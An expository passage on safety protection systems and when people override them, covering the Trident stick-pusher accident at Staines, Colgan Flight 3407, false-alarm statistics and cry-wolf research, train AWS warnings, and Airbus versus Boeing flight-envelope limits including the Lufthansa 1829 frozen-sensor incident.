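That claim is too strong if taken literally. The crew put up with three pushes over 12 seconds before anyone pulled the lever that disabled the pusher, and in that time one of them might have noticed the droop lever. But the claim fairly describes how most crews would have behaved. The disabling lever existed so that pilots could stop a malfunctioning pusher, and everything these pilots could make sense of suggested a malfunction. A different lever would not have corrected their misdiagnosis.

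### The warnings from Orly and Naples

Two earlier crews had come close to the same accident. In December 1968 the captain of a Trident leaving Orly airport in Paris raised the flaps early to climb better, without telling the co-pilot, who was flying. When it was time to reduce power, the captain moved the remaining lever, which retracted the droops. The aircraft "dropped like a brick". The co-pilot knew the captain's reputation and was alert. He saw the droop gauge moving and pushed the nose down to gain speed, while the captain extended the droops again. Neither the shaker nor the pusher operated.

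On 8 May 1970 a later model of the Trident took off from Heathrow for Naples. It had slats instead of droops, which made no practical difference. At about 1,000 feet the crew felt a shake and then immediately a push, and both happened again a few seconds later. The captain could see the ground, the speed was rising and everything looked normal, so he decided the warning was false. The third pilot turned round to deal with the shaker's circuit breakers. The co-pilot was turning to pull the override lever when he noticed the slat gauge read "up". He extended the slats and the flight continued to Naples.

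The captain, who was probably also the captain at Orly, reported the second incident so briefly that BEA investigated it as a mechanical fault. Engineers found nothing wrong, and the airline's safety branch closed the file. The government department responsible for flight operations thought the problem was mechanical and left it to the airworthiness authority, which was satisfied that there was no mechanical fault and also did nothing. The co-pilot at Orly had reported that incident through a confidential scheme, but the safety branch left confidential reports out of the index it used to connect similar incidents.

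One senior manager, Captain Lowden, saw the danger. In August 1970 he asked colleagues to consider further training and perhaps a better lock on the droop lever. The engineers kept looking for a fault, but the managers in charge of flight operations took no action. Nobody outside the cockpit learned until the inquiry that the Naples crew had been about to inhibit the pusher. That was the most useful fact about the incident, because it showed how a competent crew would interpret a push they did not understand.

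### Isolating the shaker without losing the pusher

On the Trident as originally designed, a crew that suspected a false warning from the stick shaker had instructions to silence it by pulling the override lever. They could not do this without also disabling the stick pusher, which was the more reliable device.

In 1966 a modification added two magnetic indicators, known as "dolls' eyes", to a panel behind the third pilot. They showed whether the left shaker, the right shaker or both had operated. If only one had, and the crew believed the warning was false, they could pull the circuit breaker for that side. The other shaker and the whole pusher would keep working.

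This was a good change because pilots gave up less when they correctly overrode the system. It also removed a legitimate reason for pulling the more dangerous lever. Half a century later, the locomotive at Wootton Bassett still had the older type of design, with one valve that disabled two protection systems.

One drawback of the new procedure was that the third pilot had to turn away from the flight instruments to look at the panel, as he did on the Naples flight. The procedure also could not have helped at Staines, because both probes were correctly detecting the approach of a stall. Pilots may also have kept their old habits after the modification. Most of Childs's pilots said they would pull the lever at the first shake, which was close to what the instructions had once required for a suspected false alarm.

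### "One cannot baulk everything"

The flap and droop levers were next to each other on the pedestal. Their knobs had different shapes, but pilots moved both inboard to free them from their gates. Hawker Siddeley recognised early that a pilot breaking off a landing might grab the wrong one, and fitted a baulk to prevent it. BEA then asked for the baulk to cover every occasion when pilots had to raise the flaps. The final version blocked the droop lever whenever the flap lever was set to more than 7 degrees.

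Once the flaps were fully up, nothing blocked the droop lever. In a normal climb this would hardly have mattered, because the aircraft would soon have accelerated past 225 knots. But Heathrow's noise rules required pilots to reduce thrust just after raising the flaps, which extended the unguarded period by about 100 seconds.

The baulk used flap position to indicate speed. Flap position usually tracked speed in the situation the designers had in mind, but not after a noise-abatement take-off. A captain who raised the flaps early, as happened at Orly, also unlocked the droop lever early. The inquiry recommended a baulk that depended on speed itself, which would block the droop lever for as long as moving it was dangerous.

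The inquiry did not blame Hawker Siddeley for leaving out a speed-operated baulk. Pilots had no reason to touch either lever at that stage of the climb, so a mix-up had not seemed a reasonable possibility. No other aircraft had such a baulk. "One cannot baulk everything," the inquiry wrote, and every added device makes an aircraft more complicated. It thought that before 1970 people could fairly have accused a designer who fitted such a baulk of being over-cautious.

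This defence is right as a general rule, because a baulk adds parts that can jam or receive a wrong signal, and an aircraft has dozens of controls that could cause an accident if someone moved them at the wrong time. It was weaker for this lever because the designers already knew that pilots might confuse it with its neighbour, and doing so at low speed had severe consequences. The reports from Orly and Naples also gave BEA evidence that pilots did make this mistake during the climb. One of its managers, Captain Dell, considered a speed-operated baulk in August 1970. The inquiry thought it was perhaps too much to expect BEA to have fitted one by 1972, but it criticised the airline for not telling pilots about the danger.

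The case for a baulk also depends on what happens if it wrongly blocks a lever. A pilot who cannot retract the droops has to keep the speed down and may have to return to the airport, whereas one who cannot override a false push may fly into the ground. A baulk therefore suits the droop lever much better than the override lever. Consistent with this, the inquiry recommended that the droop lever be harder to move at low speed and that pilots know more about the pusher, but it recommended no change to the override lever.

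### Pulling against a working pusher

Nearly 37 years later, on the night of 12 February 2009, the captain of Colgan Air Flight 3407 resisted the pusher without touching any lever or switch. The plane, a Bombardier Q400 turboprop, was approaching Buffalo, New York. It stalled and crashed into a house, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground.

The NTSB's *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010) describes how the crew let the speed fall. In icing conditions, they had set a switch that makes the stick shaker start at a higher speed, to allow for ice on the wings, but they had not increased their landing speed to match. For about 18 seconds a red and black bar rose on the airspeed display towards their actual speed, and neither pilot mentioned it. The stick shaker started at 131 knots and the autopilot disconnected.

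The aircraft was then at least 20 knots above its stalling speed. The captain needed to lower the nose slightly and add full power. He added some power but pulled back on the column, which raised the nose and stalled the wing. The pusher then operated three times, and each time he pulled harder.

| Event | Seconds after the shaker started | Captain's pull |
|---|---|---|
| **Shaker** | 0 | 37 lb |
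| **First push** | 7 | 41 lb |
| **Second push** | 13 | 90 lb |
| **Third push** | 23 | 160 lb |

The recording ended about four seconds after the third push. Meanwhile, the first officer had raised the flaps without being asked, which increased the stalling speed further.

The NTSB attributed the captain's reaction to surprise and confusion. It found no sign that he was following a learned procedure, and concluded that he did not recognise the push as a proper step in stall recovery. The icing switch probably contributed to the surprise, because the shaker activated 13 knots above the landing speed the crew had selected. But another Colgan captain, flying into Burlington, Vermont, after the accident, had the same surprise with the switch in the same position, and she recovered by pushing the nose forward and applying full power.

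### What the training had taught

Colgan's stall exercises covered only the approach to a stall. The pilots flew them by hand and expected each one. They recovered mainly by adding power, and instructors told them to stay within 100 feet of their starting height. Some of the airline's examiners would fail a pilot who lost more than that. Adding power while holding height works if the wing has not yet stalled, but a stalled aircraft cannot recover until its nose comes down, which makes it lose height.

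Colgan's simulator syllabus for the Q400 did not include a demonstration of the pusher, but one examiner showed it to pilots anyway. He told the NTSB that about 75% of them tried to recover by overriding it. This was his own estimate, and he did not describe a formal count. It is still revealing, because these were qualified pilots in no danger, with an instructor beside them, and most still pulled the wrong way. Pilots who have learned that a good recovery loses no height could be expected to resist a device that makes the aircraft lose height.

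It can also be hard to tell that a pusher is operating. When NTSB investigators watched a pilot stall the Q400 simulator on purpose, neither the observers nor the other pilot could tell whether the pilot or the pusher was moving the column.

An earlier crew made the same error in October 2004. The pilots of Pinnacle Airlines Flight 3701, a Bombardier regional jet, stalled at 41,000 feet. The stick pusher activated three times, and after each push they pulled back harder. The NTSB then asked the FAA to study how to make pilots more familiar with pushers. A revised industry training guide came out in 2008 but did not explicitly cover pusher training, and the NTSB rated the FAA's response unacceptable.

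After the Buffalo crash, Colgan added pusher demonstrations to its simulator training, along with stalls that began in realistic flight situations. The NTSB recommended that the FAA require similar training at all airlines whose aircraft have pushers. It also wanted pilots to practise unexpected full stalls, including ones in which the autopilot disconnects.

Such training can teach the wrong lesson. Colgan's new demonstration had pilots pull back until the pusher operated, and also showed them how to overpower it. Pilots may need to overpower a pusher that malfunctions, but practising this also rehearses what the captain did near Buffalo. Pilots also tend to hold the column against the push during the ground check before the first flight of the day, and the NTSB warned that this could carry over into flight.

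### How hard a pusher should push

An engineering manager at Bombardier told the NTSB's public hearing that the Q400's designers wanted the pusher to be strong enough to make a pilot ease off the column, but not too strong to override if the system failed. A pilot has to pull with 80 pounds of force to overcome it at first, and then 66 pounds to keep the column back. The crew can also switch the pusher off with a button on the panel in front of them.

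Overriding the Q400's stick pusher initially takes 80 pounds of force, just above the American limit of 75 pounds for a short two-handed pull. That limit is a useful guide to what pilots can manage, though it is not a standard for overriding a pusher. Most pilots could probably pull 80 pounds in an emergency, but few would do so by accident or with one hand on the thrust levers.

It is also more than three times the 25 pounds that the FAA considers suitable for disconnecting some autopilots. The difference is justified because pilots often have good reasons to override an autopilot, such as avoiding another aircraft, but almost never have a good reason to hold an aircraft in a stall. The main reason to override a pusher is therefore to deal with a malfunction.

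The Q400's pusher also operates later than most. It pushes after the wing has stalled, whereas the pushers on the Trident and on regional aircraft such as the ATR 42 and 72 act shortly before the stall. A genuine push on the Q400 is therefore never premature, which strengthens the case for making it hard to resist, but pushing later also leaves less height to recover.

### Would a harder override have saved either flight?

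A lever that took longer to operate might have helped at Staines. The Naples co-pilot discovered the retracted slats while reaching for the same lever, so a few more seconds could have made a difference. The delay would also have kept the pusher working, and the aircraft out of the deep stall, for longer. But by the third push the crew seem to have been convinced the system was faulty. If the lever had been harder to operate, they could have pulled back on the column instead, as the captain did near Buffalo.

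A lever that was harder to operate would also have made things worse for any crew with a real malfunction. Between 1965 and 1973 there were three false pushes in flight and five that were certainly or probably genuine. These numbers are too small to calculate the best design from, but they show that false pushes were a real possibility on this aircraft. Only one of the false pushes came after early 1966, so a somewhat harder lever would have been easier to justify from then on.

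A less drastic lever would have cancelled one push and left the pusher ready to operate again. The Q400 worked roughly this way when the pilot pulled on the column, because overpowering one push did not prevent the next. The captain near Buffalo therefore had three chances to stop pulling, but he overpowered the pusher each time.

More resistance would probably have done little for the Colgan flight. The captain caused the stall with a pull of 37 pounds before the pusher operated, so a stronger pusher could only have helped with the recovery. The NTSB thought the aircraft might have regained flying speed in time if he had let the pusher work and responded correctly to it. But to resist his last pull, the pusher would have needed to withstand 160 pounds, more than twice the two-handed limit. At that strength, most pilots could not stop a false push by pulling and would have to find the switch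 while the aircraft was diving.

A harder override mainly deters people who are unsure, and neither crew was hesitating by the end. The captain near Buffalo was pulling by reflex, and practice at lowering the nose after an unexpected stall warning would have been more likely to help him than a stronger pusher. The Trident's crew needed to know to check the droops if the shaker and the pusher operated together, and BEA could have told every pilot this after the Naples flight.

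## When people stop believing an alarm

Most of the Trident pilots whom Childs questioned said they would pull the override lever at the first stick shake. People judge an alarm partly by how earlier ones turned out, and if the danger is rare, most earlier alarms will have been false even if the detector is very good.

### The arithmetic of rare dangers

Suppose a protection system guards against a danger that is present in 1 of every 100,000 operating hours. It detects the danger 99% of the time and activates falsely in 1 of every 1,000 safe hours. Over 100 million hours, the danger arises 1,000 times and the system catches it 990 times. The remaining 99,999,000 safe hours produce almost 100,000 false activations, so only about 1% of all activations are genuine.

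Engineers call this share the positive predictive value. It equals genuine activations divided by all activations. The term "false alarm rate" can hide the problem because some people use it to mean the chance of a false alarm in a safe hour, which is 0.1% here, while others mean the share of alarms that are false, which is 99%.

If the system acts only when two sensors of this quality agree, and their errors are independent, both give a false signal in only 1 of every 1,000,000 safe hours. About 91% of activations are then responses to real danger, but the system misses 20 dangers in 1,000 instead of 10. The Trident's stick pusher also needed both of its probes to agree.

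Independence means that an error in one sensor makes an error in the other no more likely. In practice, ice, lightning, a shared power supply or the same software fault can mislead both at once. A small overlap removes much of the benefit:

| Design | Genuine activations in 100 million hours | Spurious activations | Share genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One sensor** | 990 | 100,000 | 1% |
| **Two sensors, independent errors** | 980 | 100 | 91% |
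| **Two sensors, 1 in 100 false signals has a shared cause** | 980 | 1,100 | 47% |
| **Two sensors, 1 in 10 false signals has a shared cause** | 980 | 10,100 | 9% |

With one sensor, making the override harder with a stiffer lever or an extra step would hinder about 100 correct overrides for every mistaken one it might prevent. With two independent sensors, about nine in ten activations are genuine, so a harder override is much easier to justify.

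Overriding an automated control can be the wrong policy even when most of its activations are false. Suppose only 1% are genuine, but ignoring a real danger does a thousand times as much harm as obeying a false activation. People with no other information should then obey every time. With the same 1% share, obeying is the better policy whenever that ratio is above about 100 to 1. People who have experienced 99 false alarms may find this hard to accept.

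Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, concluded that collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of a car's collision warnings would precede a real one, even with a sensitive detector that rarely gave false alarms. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, made the same point about detectors that signal only on very strong evidence.

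Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, studied air traffic control centres that handle aircraft between airports. They estimated that 62% of conflict alerts, which warn that aircraft are getting too close to each other, and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts that one system in West Africa had produced over 11 months and judged 313 of them false. Technical problems contributed to the false alerts, as did the rarity of real conflicts.

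### Setting the threshold

A collision-warning system might combine distance and closing speed into a risk score. Scores are usually higher before a real collision than in ordinary traffic, but the ranges overlap because a driver about to change lanes may approach the car ahead quickly. The designer has to choose the score above which the alarm sounds. Lowering that threshold catches more real dangers but also produces more false alarms.

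Signal detection theory separates the choice of alarm threshold from the quality of the detector. It measures quality as sensitivity (d′), the difference between the average scores in danger and in safety, divided by the spread of the scores. Better sensors or software can increase sensitivity, while moving the threshold only exchanges false alarms for missed dangers, or the reverse.

The one-sensor system above has a sensitivity of about 5.4, which is extremely good, if both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width. But raising its threshold until half of its activations were genuine would cut detection from 99% to about 87%, so the system would miss about 130 dangers in 1,000 instead of 10. Adding a second independent sensor worked much better because it added information.

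Strigini and Gadala (2020), in *Human Factors Standards and the Hard Human Factor Problems*, criticise the instruction in a medical alarm standard to minimise both false alarms and misses. They argue that it hides the need to trade one against the other. They also note that users may become less responsive to an alarm when designers make it more sensitive, so lowering the threshold may not reduce the number of dangers people miss.

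One way to choose a threshold is to decide how many false alarms people can tolerate and then catch as many dangers as possible within that limit. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) uses this method for a system that detects hidden road hazards from sound. False positive limits of 1%, 2% and 5% produced 58, 107 and 262 false alarms per hour of safe driving. These rates are rough because they come from only about six minutes of hazard-free recordings. But even the lowest is about one alarm a minute, which no driver would put up with, and a designer looking only at the percentages might miss the problem.

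### Crying wolf in the laboratory

Psychologists call the loss of response after repeated false alarms the cry-wolf effect. Breznitz (1984), in *Cry Wolf*, studied it by threatening volunteers with an electric shock. If the shock did not come, people tended to react with less fear to the next similar threat. In some of the experiments, Breznitz gave three warnings over three minutes, during which the volunteers could take steps to protect themselves. Most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began, which suggests that the later warnings changed few people's decisions.

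Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, measured how people respond when they know some alarms are false. They gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, responding to roughly three-quarters of the alarms when three-quarters were true. The other 10% or so responded to all of them or none. Bliss (1993) reported in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, a dissertation on the same students, that more urgent alarms changed the response rate only modestly.

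Matching, or responding to alarms at the rate they are true, is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, a person who responds to all of them is right 75% of the time. A person who responds to a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time and ignores a quarter of the real dangers. If 25% of alarms are true, matching means ignoring three-quarters of the real dangers.

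People do much better if they can check the alarm. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments in which 256 participants did a quality-control task with the help of an alarm while also doing other work. The researchers varied the share of true alarms from 10% to 90% by changing how often faults occurred, just as the share would change if a danger became rarer or more common.

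In the first experiment, participants had no way to check an alarm. When half or fewer of the alarms were true, most participants ignored a significant number of them. In the second, participants could check each alarm against the underlying data, though this took time from another task. The cry-wolf effect was much smaller, and it stayed small when the researchers made checking take more work. Adding a further task changed how people responded, so an operator who has the data but is too busy to look at it may not benefit as much.

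This helps explain why the Trident co-pilot on the Naples flight responded correctly after happening to glance at the slat gauge, while the crew at Staines had only seconds to find the same kind of information.

### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

An alarm gives information when it is silent as well as when it sounds. Researchers use "compliance" for acting on an alarm when it sounds, and "reliance" for attending to other things while it is silent. A pilot who lowers the nose when the stick shaker starts is complying with it, and one who stops watching the airspeed because it has not started is relying on it.

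False alarms should reduce compliance, and missed dangers should reduce reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether these effects are separate. They asked 32 students to keep a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that was hard to read. The gauge went out of range in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no alarm, one had a perfect alarm, and two had alarms that were right in 60% of trials. One of these imperfect alarms gave false alarms, and the other missed dangers. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

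| Group | Failures the alarm caught, out of 40 | False alarms in 40 safe trials | Average time to respond to a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No alarm** | – | – | 0.82 s |
| **Perfect alarm** | 40 | 0 | 0.42 s |
| **Alarm prone to misses** | 8 | 0 | 0.88 s |
| **Alarm prone to false alarms** | 40 | 32 | 1.91 s |

Students whose alarm caught every failure but often sounded falsely took more than twice as long to respond as students with no alarm, and were worse at telling failures from safe trials. They still agreed with 93% of the true alarms, but apparently only after checking the gauge. More than half of their alarms were true, compared with 1% in the one-sensor example. Students whose alarm often missed failures responded in 0.37 seconds on the rare occasions when it sounded, because they knew it gave no false alarms.

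False alarms also made people less willing to rely on the alarm's silence. The alarm that often sounded falsely never missed a failure, so students using it could safely have ignored the gauge whenever it was silent. But they followed the target less accurately than students with the perfect alarm, even in trials where nothing went wrong and no alarm sounded. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to see the whole system as unreliable, although the frequent interruptions may also have distracted the students.

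The experiment was small, with about eight students in each group, and the failures were far more common than a stall or a collision. The students also had at least 18 seconds to respond to each failure, so double-checking had little downside. A pilot close to the ground may not have that long.

Losing reliance isn't always harmful. Strigini and Gadala warn that people may depend so completely on a very reliable alarm that they miss dangers they would have noticed without it. Someone who keeps watching the instruments is better prepared if the alarm fails to sound, but has less attention for other tasks. A loss of compliance is more dangerous in a protection system, because it leads people to override genuine activations.

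### Controllers who kept responding

False alarms may not always have these effects, even where they are common. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for the cry-wolf effect among air traffic controllers, using the recorded tracks of aircraft around 495 real conflict alerts. They found that 45% of the alerts were false, with the share varying from 28% to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that these controllers responded more slowly. Controllers had often already told an aircraft to change course before the alert sounded.

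These controllers could see the aircraft on their screens, and their job was to watch for conflicts. In the terms of the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, they could check each alert, and they had often checked the situation before it sounded. More than half of the alerts were also true. This is good evidence that trained people can tolerate many false alarms if they can see the danger for themselves. It's weaker evidence about a stick pusher or an emergency brake, which acts before most people have assessed the danger.

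The public usually has less information than a controller, and field evidence on public warnings supports the opposite conclusion. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%, with other factors held constant. This is a statistical association, so areas with more false alarms may differ in ways the researchers could not measure. But it is consistent with how people describe their own behaviour. A resident of Carnation, Washington, who had heard repeated false alarms from an evacuation siren told the science magazine Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real.

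### Cancelling a warning by habit

A person can also fail to act on an alarm they believe. The Automatic Warning System (AWS), which the crew at Wootton Bassett disabled, sounds the same horn for red signals, yellow signals and some speed restrictions. The driver then has two seconds on faster trains, or 2.7 on slower ones, to press a button before the brakes come on.

Nearly all of these warnings correctly indicate a restrictive signal or speed limit ahead. But they usually call only for what the driver was already going to do, and the response is always to press the same button. In a survey of 277 British drivers, 56% said they had cancelled a warning "automatically" at least once. Most of them said it had happened between one and six times, and only 2% of all drivers surveyed reported doing it daily. The true figures may be higher, because people have trouble remembering what they do without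 thinking.

Pressing the button prevents AWS from braking the train. A driver who presses it by reflex therefore overrides a protection system without deciding to. Afterwards, a yellow and black disc in the cab reminds the driver of the warning, but AWS does not check whether the train slows down.

The short time limit probably strengthens the habit of cancelling automatically, because a driver who stops to think about what the horn means risks an unwanted brake application, as happened at Wootton Bassett. About a fifth of the reasons drivers gave for cancelling automatically concerned the use of AWS for things other than signals, such as a temporary speed restriction that seemed less important. In their study of AWS, McLeod, Walker and colleagues argue that understanding how drivers perform with it requires attention to the context in which they work.

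Drivers would be less likely to respond out of habit if AWS required a response less often and if they had to know what the warning was about to give the right one. Making AWS more accurate would do little, because its warnings are already accurate. A stiffer button would probably not help either, since drivers could learn to press it just as automatically. Approval prompts from AI agents can produce a similar habit.

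### Making an alarm easier to believe

Designers can change how people respond to an alarm without changing how hard it is to override. The most direct way is to reduce false activations, for example by improving the sensors or by keeping the system inactive when the danger is very unlikely. If the one-sensor system operated only in conditions where the danger was 100 times as common, about half of its activations would be genuine, even with the same detector. Similarly, the EU requires lane corrections only at solid lines. In both cases, the system gives no help if the danger arises outside those conditions.

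Another option is to leave out alarms about things the person has probably already noticed. Wickens and colleagues saw no need to substantially change the formulas behind conflict alerts, but suggested adapting the system to help with conflicts that are hard to visualise. In a Dutch trial of a new warning for train drivers, which included four weeks in service, drivers preferred the warning to sound infrequently and to leave them just enough time to react.

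Delaying a warning until the last moment reduces false alarms but leaves drivers less time to react. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) asked young drivers watching dashcam videos to indicate whether a hazard was on the left or the right. When beeps sounded half a second before the hazard began, participants located it an average of 77 milliseconds after it began, compared with 289 milliseconds when the beeps and the hazard began together. The early beeps reduced accuracy by only about 3%. But every beep in that experiment accompanied a real hazard, and earlier warnings on the road would include more false alarms. The evidence on how much false alarms matter to drivers is mixed. Song and Wolfe cite studies in which false alarms made people respond less, but also simulator studies in which drivers braked sooner with warnings than without them,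 even when the false alarm rate was above 20%.

Graded warnings offer a compromise. A system with two sensors could give a quiet caution when one detects a danger and intervene only when both do. Most false alarms would then be cautions, which do little harm, and people would have good reason to trust the intervention. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (2026), a study of volcano warnings, likewise suggests presenting alerts as signs of raised risk, because people lose trust fastest when they take an alert as a firm prediction and nothing happens.

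Graded warnings work only if people distinguish between the levels, and they may not. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, false alarms made students trust an alarm's silence less, and Trident pilots may have confused the shaker's record with the pusher's. Strigini and Gadala point out that making a caution louder to regain attention could make matters worse, because people who ignore a warning have often heard it.

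An alarm can also show why it sounded. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, distinguish random false alarms, which drivers cannot interpret, from unnecessary alarms, which have a visible cause in a situation the driver does not consider dangerous. If a collision warning highlights a car braking ahead, the driver can at least see that the system is working, whereas a warning with no apparent cause makes it seem faulty. Openness about uncertainty can help too. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* cites research suggesting that it can keep imperfect forecasts credible.

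When a protection system acts within seconds, its explanation has to be short and specific enough to change what the person does next. At Staines, a single message naming the retracted droops as the reason for the push would have shown the crew what was wrong and how to fix it, which one warning light among several did not. If the push had been spurious, a crew who could see that the droops were extended would have had better reason to pull the lever.

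## Soft limits and hard limits

Trident pilots could switch off the stick pusher, and the captain near Buffalo overpowered his by pulling harder. Since the A320 entered service in 1988, Airbus has built airliners with hard limits, which means the computers do not carry out a command that would take the aircraft past those limits, however far the pilot moves the stick. Boeing's computer-controlled airliners have soft limits, which resist the pilot but give way to enough force. Pilots and engineers have disagreed ever since about whether the pilot or the computer should have final authority.

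### How Airbus and Boeing limit a manoeuvre

Airbus uses the term "control laws" for the rules that turn stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. When everything works, the aircraft is in normal law and has all its protections. If equipment fails, it may drop to alternate law, which keeps only some of them, or to direct law, which has none.

The limit on angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, prevents a stall. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU (2015), describes how it works on the A321. Airbus sets two values, AlphaProt and the slightly larger AlphaMax. Once the angle reaches AlphaProt in manual flight, the computers stop trimming the nose up any further, and the position of the sidestick sets a target angle of attack. Releasing the stick gives AlphaProt, and pulling it all the way back gives AlphaMax, the largest angle the pilot can command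 with the stick. Both values fall as the aircraft's Mach number (its speed relative to the speed of sound) rises.

The limit on bank is partly soft. An A320-family aircraft holds any bank up to 33 degrees when the pilot releases the stick. To bank more steeply, the pilot has to hold the stick to one side, and even with full stick the bank stops at 67 degrees.

The third limit is on load factor, the lift on the aircraft as a multiple of its weight. With the flaps retracted, the computers keep it between 2.5 g and minus 1 g. A level turn at 67 degrees of bank takes about 2.5 g, so a pilot in a steep level turn reaches the bank limit and the load factor limit at about the same point.

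Boeing's 777, which entered service in 1995, uses force instead. The pilot uses the trim switches to set the speed at which the aircraft flies without pushing or pulling on the column, and the computers compensate for changes in thrust and flap position. The stall protection limits how low the pilot can set that speed, so the pilot has to pull harder and harder to fly much slower.

| | Airbus A320 family in normal law | Boeing 777 in normal mode |
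|---|---|---|
| **Angle of attack** | Full back stick gives AlphaMax and no more | The pull gets heavier and the stick shaker operates, but the pilot can continue into a stall |
| **Bank** | Stops at 67 degrees | Beyond 35 degrees the wheel pushes back, but the pilot can hold it over |
| **Load factor** | Stops at 2.5 g | A harder pull gives more g, with no cap |

A 777 pilot can also disconnect the main flight computers with a single switch. Airbus pilots have no equivalent control for the protections, so to get past a hard limit they have to force the aircraft out of normal law by switching off equipment the computers depend on.

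### The flights each side cites

The best argument for hard limits is that they let a pilot in an emergency use the aircraft's full performance without having to judge where the limit is. With hard limits, a pilot warned of high ground ahead can pull the stick fully back at once. With soft limits, the pilot has to find the steepest safe climb by feel, in a few seconds, and may stop short of it or stall. The captain near Buffalo stalled his aircraft by pulling back in response to a stall warning. With a hard limit and working sensors, the same pull would not have stalled it.

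Supporters of hard limits often cite US Airways Flight 1549, an A320 that lost almost all thrust after hitting geese on 15 January 2009. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed it on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. The NTSB found that the angle-of-attack protection was active in the last 150 feet and let Sullenberger pull the stick fully back without risking a stall. It also found that another software feature, which damps slow pitching motions, weakened the response to his last pull, so the flight also gives some support to the case against hard limits.

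Boeing argues that designers cannot foresee every emergency and that the pilot may need performance the designer has ruled out. Certification rules require an airliner's structure to withstand one and a half times the highest load expected in service, so an aircraft with a limit of 2.5 g should survive 3.75 g, though perhaps with permanent damage that a pilot would accept to avoid hitting a mountain. Pilots can use this extra strength only at high speed, because below about 1.6 times its normal stalling speed, an aircraft stalls before it reaches 2.5 g.

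The usual example is China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 that lost power from one engine over the Pacific on 19 February 1985, rolled over and fell from 41,000 feet to about 9,500. The crew pulled about 5 g while recovering. The aircraft's wings bent and it lost parts of its tail, but the crew landed in San Francisco with everyone alive. A hard limit of 2.5 g would have halved the load they could pull, but a hard limit on bank might well have prevented the roll that started the fall.

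Critics of Airbus also point out that its hard limits can disappear when the crew is already in trouble. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, an A330, over the Atlantic. The flight computers switched to alternate law, which has no hard limit on angle of attack. A co-pilot pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. Pilots who have spent years flying with stall protection may have had little practice at preventing stalls themselves.

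These flights cannot show which approach is safer, because nobody can count the flights in which a limit prevented an accident without anyone noticing, and the two manufacturers' aircraft differ in many other ways. The flights do show that a hard limit helps most when a frightened pilot pulls too hard, and a soft limit when the aircraft is already in a state its designers did not expect. Either type can also act on false data, which is when the difference between them matters most.

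### Frozen sensors after Bilbao

Lufthansa Flight 1829, an A321 with 109 people on board, took off from Bilbao in rain at 07:48 on 5 November 2014. The aircraft had three angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes that turn with the airflow, and each fed its own air data reference unit (ADR). According to Airbus's analysis in the BFU report, two of the vanes froze at about 19,500 feet, where the air was −35°C. From then on, both sent the computers a constant angle of about 4.5 degrees.

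That reading did no harm at first. But the aircraft was getting faster as it climbed, so AlphaProt fell, reaching 4.2 degrees by 08:03. The commander noticed that the band marking the protection on the speed display was rising unusually fast. The co-pilot reduced the rate of climb to let the aircraft accelerate. This would have been a good response if the aircraft had really been too slow, but here the extra speed lowered AlphaProt further.

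The co-pilot then disengaged the autopilot, and the protection took effect immediately. The computers lowered the nose to bring the measured angle back to AlphaProt, but the vanes were frozen, so the measurement did not change and the computers kept lowering the nose. The co-pilot pulled the stick as far as three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. After about 45 seconds the commander took over, pulled the stick fully back and levelled off at 27,000 feet, almost 4,000 feet below where the descent had begun.

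Full back stick worked because it commanded AlphaMax, which was 5.8 degrees when the descent started, still above the frozen reading of 4.5 degrees. At a higher Mach number, AlphaMax could also have fallen below that reading. The computers would then have kept lowering the nose even with the stick fully back, and the crew could not have used the stick to stop the descent.

The third vane was working. About a minute after the descent began, the computers rejected its data because it disagreed with the other two. The two frozen vanes agreed with each other because the same icing conditions had affected both.

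The commander had to keep the stick more than halfway back to stay level. The crew searched the quick reference handbook but found no procedure that fit, and resetting two of the flight computers made no difference. They exchanged text messages with Lufthansa's technicians, who first suggested that, if necessary, they turn off the third ADR, which had the correct data. The crew turned it off at 08:36, saw no change and turned it back on. At 08:52 the technicians wrote that the first two sensors might be frozen.

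The crew switched off the second ADR at 08:59, 55 minutes after the descent began. The computers had already rejected the third, so the aircraft dropped to alternate law and the protection stopped. The commander no longer needed to hold the stick back, and the autopilot worked again. They landed safely at 09:49.

Turning off an ADR takes one light press of a button. The hard part was working out that this would help and which unit to turn off, which took two pilots and a team on the ground most of an hour. They had that long only because pulling the stick fully back had stopped the descent.

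### A procedure that needs no diagnosis

The European and American regulators made an emergency procedure compulsory within five weeks. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2015) gives three situations in which the crew must keep one ADR on and turn the other two off:

- The speed is above the lowest the crew can select, but the nose keeps dropping and pulling the stick back does not stop it. The crew must act immediately.
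- In steady, level flight, the red strip that marks AlphaMax on the speed display completely covers the black and amber strip that marks AlphaProt.
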